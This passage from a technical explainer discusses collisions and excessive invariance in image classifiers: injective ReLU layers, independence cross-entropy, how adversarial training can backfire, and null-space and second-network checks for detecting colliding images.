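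A layer with random weights must be much wider than the structured design to be injective. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that weights drawn from a bell curve have a threshold ratio of outputs to inputs. As the layer grows, the probability that it is injective tends to 0 below this ratio and to 1 above it. The ratio lies between 4 and 7, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* had placed it between 3.3 and 10.5, and later work had lowered the upper bound to below 8. About half the units are active for a typical input, so twice as many outputs as inputs would be roughly enough if only typical inputs mattered. The threshold is higher because even the input with the fewest active units must have enough of them. For 150,528 pixel values, the threshold is about a million outputs, compared with 301,056 for the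 structured design.

Checking whether a trained layer is injective is difficult, because the number of input regions with different sets of active units can grow exponentially with the layer's size. A designer can avoid the check by building the paired rows into the weights. Doubling the width at every layer would soon become impractical, but *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* shows that a deep network can be injective with only about a doubling overall. A layer that fails the condition may still be injective on a restricted set of inputs. For example, a ReLU loses no information if it receives only positive numbers.

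### Making the scores use all the evidence

A classifier built from invertible layers can still have harmful collisions if it uses only part of their output. The fully invertible RevNet classifies images by their scores, z_s, and ignores its other outputs, z_n, which made the logit metamers of Jacobsen and colleagues possible.

They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Once the network's scores predict the label well, the objective gives no reward for using more evidence. If every cat in the training set has both whiskers and pointed ears, the network can compute its scores from the ears alone. An attacker can then alter the whiskers without changing the scores.

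An invertible network keeps the unused evidence in z_n, so training can penalise it for being there. Jacobsen and colleagues' *independence cross-entropy* adds a second classifier that learns to predict the label from z_n, while the network learns to make it fail. Let p be the probability that the main classifier gives the correct class, and q the probability that the second one gives it. The network minimises

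−log p + log q.

If p and q are both 0.9, the total is 0. If the network removes evidence from z_n until the second classifier can only guess among ten digits, q falls to 0.1 and the total falls to about −2.2. Another term encourages the numbers in z_n to follow independent bell curves.

The justification comes from information theory. Write I(y; z) for the amount of information that z gives about the label y. Since an invertible network loses nothing about the image x,

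I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

The last term is what the scores add for someone who already knows z_n. If z_n reveals nothing about the label, the scores have to supply everything. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the scores then keep all the label information in an altered set of images, under three assumptions:

- Training has removed all information about the label from z_n.
- The alterations don't make z_n more informative.
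- Knowing z_n doesn't make the scores more informative than they are alone.

The third assumption would fail if, for example, an altered image's label depended on whether a number in z_s matched one in z_n. The two numbers together would then reveal the label, though neither would alone. An attacker has no reason to satisfy the second or third assumption.

In Jacobsen and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, training didn't satisfy the first assumption either. The error of a separate classifier that used only z_n rose from 0.34% to 27.70%. Guessing would give an error of about 90%, so the classifier could still identify most digits from z_n, although they treat the problem as fixed. The main classifier's error barely changed, at 0.38% compared with 0.39% for ordinary training. The new objective did help, since replacing z_n in their example pictures now changed a digit's style but not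 its identity.

They also trained networks on digits with one extra pixel whose position indicated the correct label, then removed that pixel for testing. An ordinary ResNet got 73.80% of the test digits wrong. The invertible network got 57.09% wrong with ordinary training and 34.73% with the new objective. In a second version, where background textures indicated the label, the corresponding errors were 87.83%, 73.71% and 59.99%. The paper's headline improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points are relative to the ResNet. Compared with ordinary training of the same invertible network, the new objective reduced the error by 22 and 14 points.

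### When training for robustness backfires

Adversarial training protects against sensitivity-based adversarial examples. It changes each training image by up to a limit ε per pixel, in the way most likely to fool the network, and keeps the original label. If a change within the limit alters the true label, the network learns a wrong answer.

Suppose an image has two pixels, each with brightness from 0 to 1, and the correct label is "left" or "right", depending on which pixel is brighter. The image (0.8, 0.2) is "left". If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.4, they can turn it into (0.4, 0.6), which is "right". A network that labels the original correctly and is robust to every permitted change must also label the new image "left", which is wrong.

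Lowering ε to 0.2 removes this error, because the left pixel then stays brighter. But the network has no guaranteed protection against harmless dimming to (0.3, 0.1), which changes one pixel by 0.5. Any ε large enough to cover the dimming also covers changes that alter the label. For the image (0.55, 0.45), the label changes once both pixels move by just over 0.05, so even 0.2 is too large.

A measure of distance would avoid the conflict if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

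*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a defence that creates exact collisions. A digit classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. Small changes rarely affect it, because most pixels in the MNIST digits are already close to 0 or 1. But rounding also erases a faint stroke with a brightness of 0.45, so a 1 that someone has turned into a 4 with such strokes becomes identical to the original 1.

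Tramèr and colleagues tested the problem by asking 40 people to label altered images of digits. For each of 100 original images, a program found a training image from another class that was similar after small shifts and rotations, then altered the original to resemble it. Altering pixels by up to 0.3 changed people's label for 21 of the 100 digits, and altering them by up to 0.4 did so for 37. The table shows how often each network agreed with people's new label.

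| Network | A few pixels changed | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained with ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained with a limit on overall distance | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Some of these changes are larger than the networks were designed to resist. The sample is also small, as 33% of 21 digits is only seven. The result depends on which undefended network is used for comparison. The network trained with ε = 0.3 did no worse than the undefended network in the 2019 paper, which agreed with people on 54% of the digits with a few changed pixels and on none of those changed by up to 0.3.

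A series of networks trained with increasing limits (ε) gives stronger evidence. The networks agreed with people less as ε rose, and Tramèr and colleagues report that even those trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended networks. A cautious limit therefore doesn't avoid the problem completely.

The clearest example of a network that ignores meaningful changes is one with a mathematical guarantee. Its developers proved that it would keep the correct answer for 87% of test digits when no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Across all 100 digits that a program altered within this limit, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the true label never changes within the limit.

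Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a robust clue can predict the labels in a dataset without defining them. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8. Tramèr and colleagues reduced networks' reliance on such clues by shifting and rotating digits during training. This improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large perturbation limits still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

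These tests measure the network's final answer. Adversarial training may make that answer too resistant to change while reducing harmful collisions in the network's features. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which adversarial training made it harder to find images with different content but nearly the same scores. Feather and colleagues likewise found that people could recognise more of the images that matched an adversarially trained network's features.

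Results for photographs are also mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated their walks from a photograph A towards a picture B on networks trained to resist changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Between A and pairs of final images, ResNet-50's average confidence in A's class was 0.56 with standard training and 0.83 with adversarial training. For DeiT-S, it fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Adversarial training made the final images less similar to B for both networks, so the attacker had to leave more visible traces. The typical difference per colour value rose from about 2 to 7 for ResNet-50 and from 3 to 12 for DeiT-S.

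### Are the permitted changes to blame?

Defenders of robustness training can reply that the fault lies in the set of permitted changes. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, tested a different set. Their measure, Projected Displacement, treats a change as dangerous if it moves an image towards training images from other classes. For an image x, a change δ and an image x̃ from another class, it calculates

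max(δ·u, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖),

where u is the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. The threat is the largest value over 50 comparison images from each other class.

Suppose x is at (0, 0) and the only comparison image is at (4, 0). The change (2, 0) has a threat of 2/2 = 1, because it goes halfway to the other image. The change (0, 10) is five times as large but has a threat of 0.

Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of harmless damage, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared this damage with edits that turned one photograph into another of a different class. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, much of the damage was as large as the edits. Projected Displacement separated most of the damage from the edits. DreamSim, a network trained on people's judgements of similarity, did too, but an attacker can also target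 the network behind such a measure.

This supports the reply, because a better set of permitted changes removes part of the conflict. However, replacing a whole photograph is easy to recognise. Pasting a strawberry over a hermit crab changes the subject but may not move the image towards any of the comparison images. The experiment also tests only the measure, not whether training with it reduces harmful invariance.

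Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier is fully robust up to a threat of 1 if the threat measure uses the exact boundaries between the true labels. Robustness and accuracy then no longer conflict, but knowing those boundaries amounts to solving the classification task, as the proof by Tramèr and colleagues would suggest.

### Measuring what a layer discards

A defender can also look for collisions in a finished network. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* divides each input to a linear layer into a part that affects the output and a part in the null space. Its score is

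‖Px‖ / ‖x‖, with P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W,

where Px is the part that affects the output. For the toy layer that adds two pixels, (4, 4), (3, 5) and (8, 0) all give 8. The layer uses the (4, 4) part of each, so their scores are 1, 0.97 and 0.71. A threshold of 0.9 would flag (8, 0) as unusual.

The method also adds the score to the training objective, but the published formula seems to have the wrong sign. It would lower the scores of ordinary training images, even though the test flags low scores as unusual.

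The experiments tested whether the method could detect unfamiliar classes, not deliberate collisions. A small network learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 64 features per image, and the other five classes served as outliers. Averaged over all 252 ways of choosing the five classes, the method beat several dedicated detectors but not the best three, one of which measures the distance to the nearest training examples. The scores of known and unknown classes overlapped, so any threshold would cause errors. *Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) lists later null-space methods for the same purpose, including one that uses angles instead of lengths.

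A check for collisions must examine the input to the layer where they occur, because no later check can tell the colliding images apart. For DeiT-Tiny, a defender would have to examine the image patches before the first layer. This method can't help with ViT-Large's first layer, which has no null space, or with collisions caused by a ReLU.

An attacker who knows the threshold can change the direction of the discarded part while keeping its length ordinary. In DeiT-Tiny, where the discarded part has 112,896 dimensions, the attacker could replace it with the corresponding part of another photograph. Its length would look normal, and the first layer's output would change only because of rounding and pixel limits. A better check would test whether the discarded part fits the rest of the picture, for example by predicting it from the part the layer keeps.

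### Comparing pixels or using a second network

If a defender has both images, comparing their pixels can expose a collision, as PSNR did for the images that Ozbulak and colleagues distorted. But a strict comparison also rejects harmless crops and shifts, and a loose one accepts small edits that change the meaning, such as the 20-pixel change that turns a 3 into a 5. Pixel comparison is therefore better for confirming that two files are near-copies than for determining whether they show the same thing.

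A second network can help detect collisions because it usually ignores different details. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured how similar their final images were to B using LPIPS based on AlexNet. For the standard ResNet-50, the average distance was 0.002, where 0 means identical features. AlexNet's features for these images were therefore almost identical to its features for B, while ResNet-50 still gave the images A's label. A defender could flag such disagreements, but classifiers also disagree about many ordinary photographs, so flagging every disagreement would cause many false alarms.

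An attacker who has both networks can search for an image that fools both. For null-space collisions, the rank-nullity theorem shows how much room remains. DeiT-Tiny's first layer discards 576 of the 768 dimensions in each patch. A second DeiT-Tiny with different weights also discards about 576, so the two must share at least

576 + 576 − 768 = 384

null directions. Three such networks share at least 192, and only with a fourth does the guaranteed overlap disappear. Adding one ViT-Large that uses the same patches would rule out exact null-space collisions at the first layer straight away. It wouldn't rule out approximate collisions or collisions in later layers.

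Keeping the second network secret, as Apple planned to do with its second image hash, makes collisions harder to find. This protection weakens if the network leaks or the attacker can test many images against it.

### Would smaller networks or regularisation help?

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce collisions but leave testing for future work. Linear algebra shows that most of them would do little to shrink a null space.

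They expect smaller networks to have fewer collisions, because a larger weight matrix is more likely to have a null direction. But in their own first-layer counts, the small DeiT-Tiny has far more null directions than DeiT-Base or ViT-Large, because shrinking a network usually reduces the number of outputs relative to inputs. DeiT-Tiny does have fewer across all its layers, 7,490 compared with 27,653 for DeiT-Base, but images may be unable to reach many of the null directions in later layers.

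*Spectral normalisation* divides a layer's weight matrix W by its largest stretch factor, which limits the layer's sensitivity. The null space stays the same, because if Wv = 0 before the division, it is still zero afterwards. Null directions depend on the smallest stretch factors, which Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) note can vary independently of the largest.

*Pruning* removes weights or whole units. Removing an output unit removes one condition that a null direction must satisfy, so the null space stays the same or grows. Setting single weights to zero can occasionally shrink it. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) share the null direction (1, −1), but changing the second row to (1, 0) removes it. But pruning cannot reduce DeiT-Tiny's first-layer null space below 576 dimensions per patch while the layer still has 768 inputs and 192 outputs.

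*Weight decay* pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each training step. Like spectral normalisation, this scaling alone leaves the null space unchanged. But weight decay can create almost null directions during training, because weights shrink wherever the training data produce no gradient to counteract the decay. With a decay of 0.01% per step, such weights would shrink to about 0.005% of their original size after 100,000 steps.

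Careful initialisation can start a wide enough layer with no small stretch factors, but training may reintroduce them. A designer could add a penalty that keeps the smallest factor away from zero throughout training. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs would still have null directions, so the designer would have to change its shape to remove them. For example, cutting DeiT-Tiny's patches from 16 × 16 to 8 × 8 pixels would give each patch 192 inputs and 192 outputs. This would remove the guaranteed null space, but the network would have to process four times as many patches.
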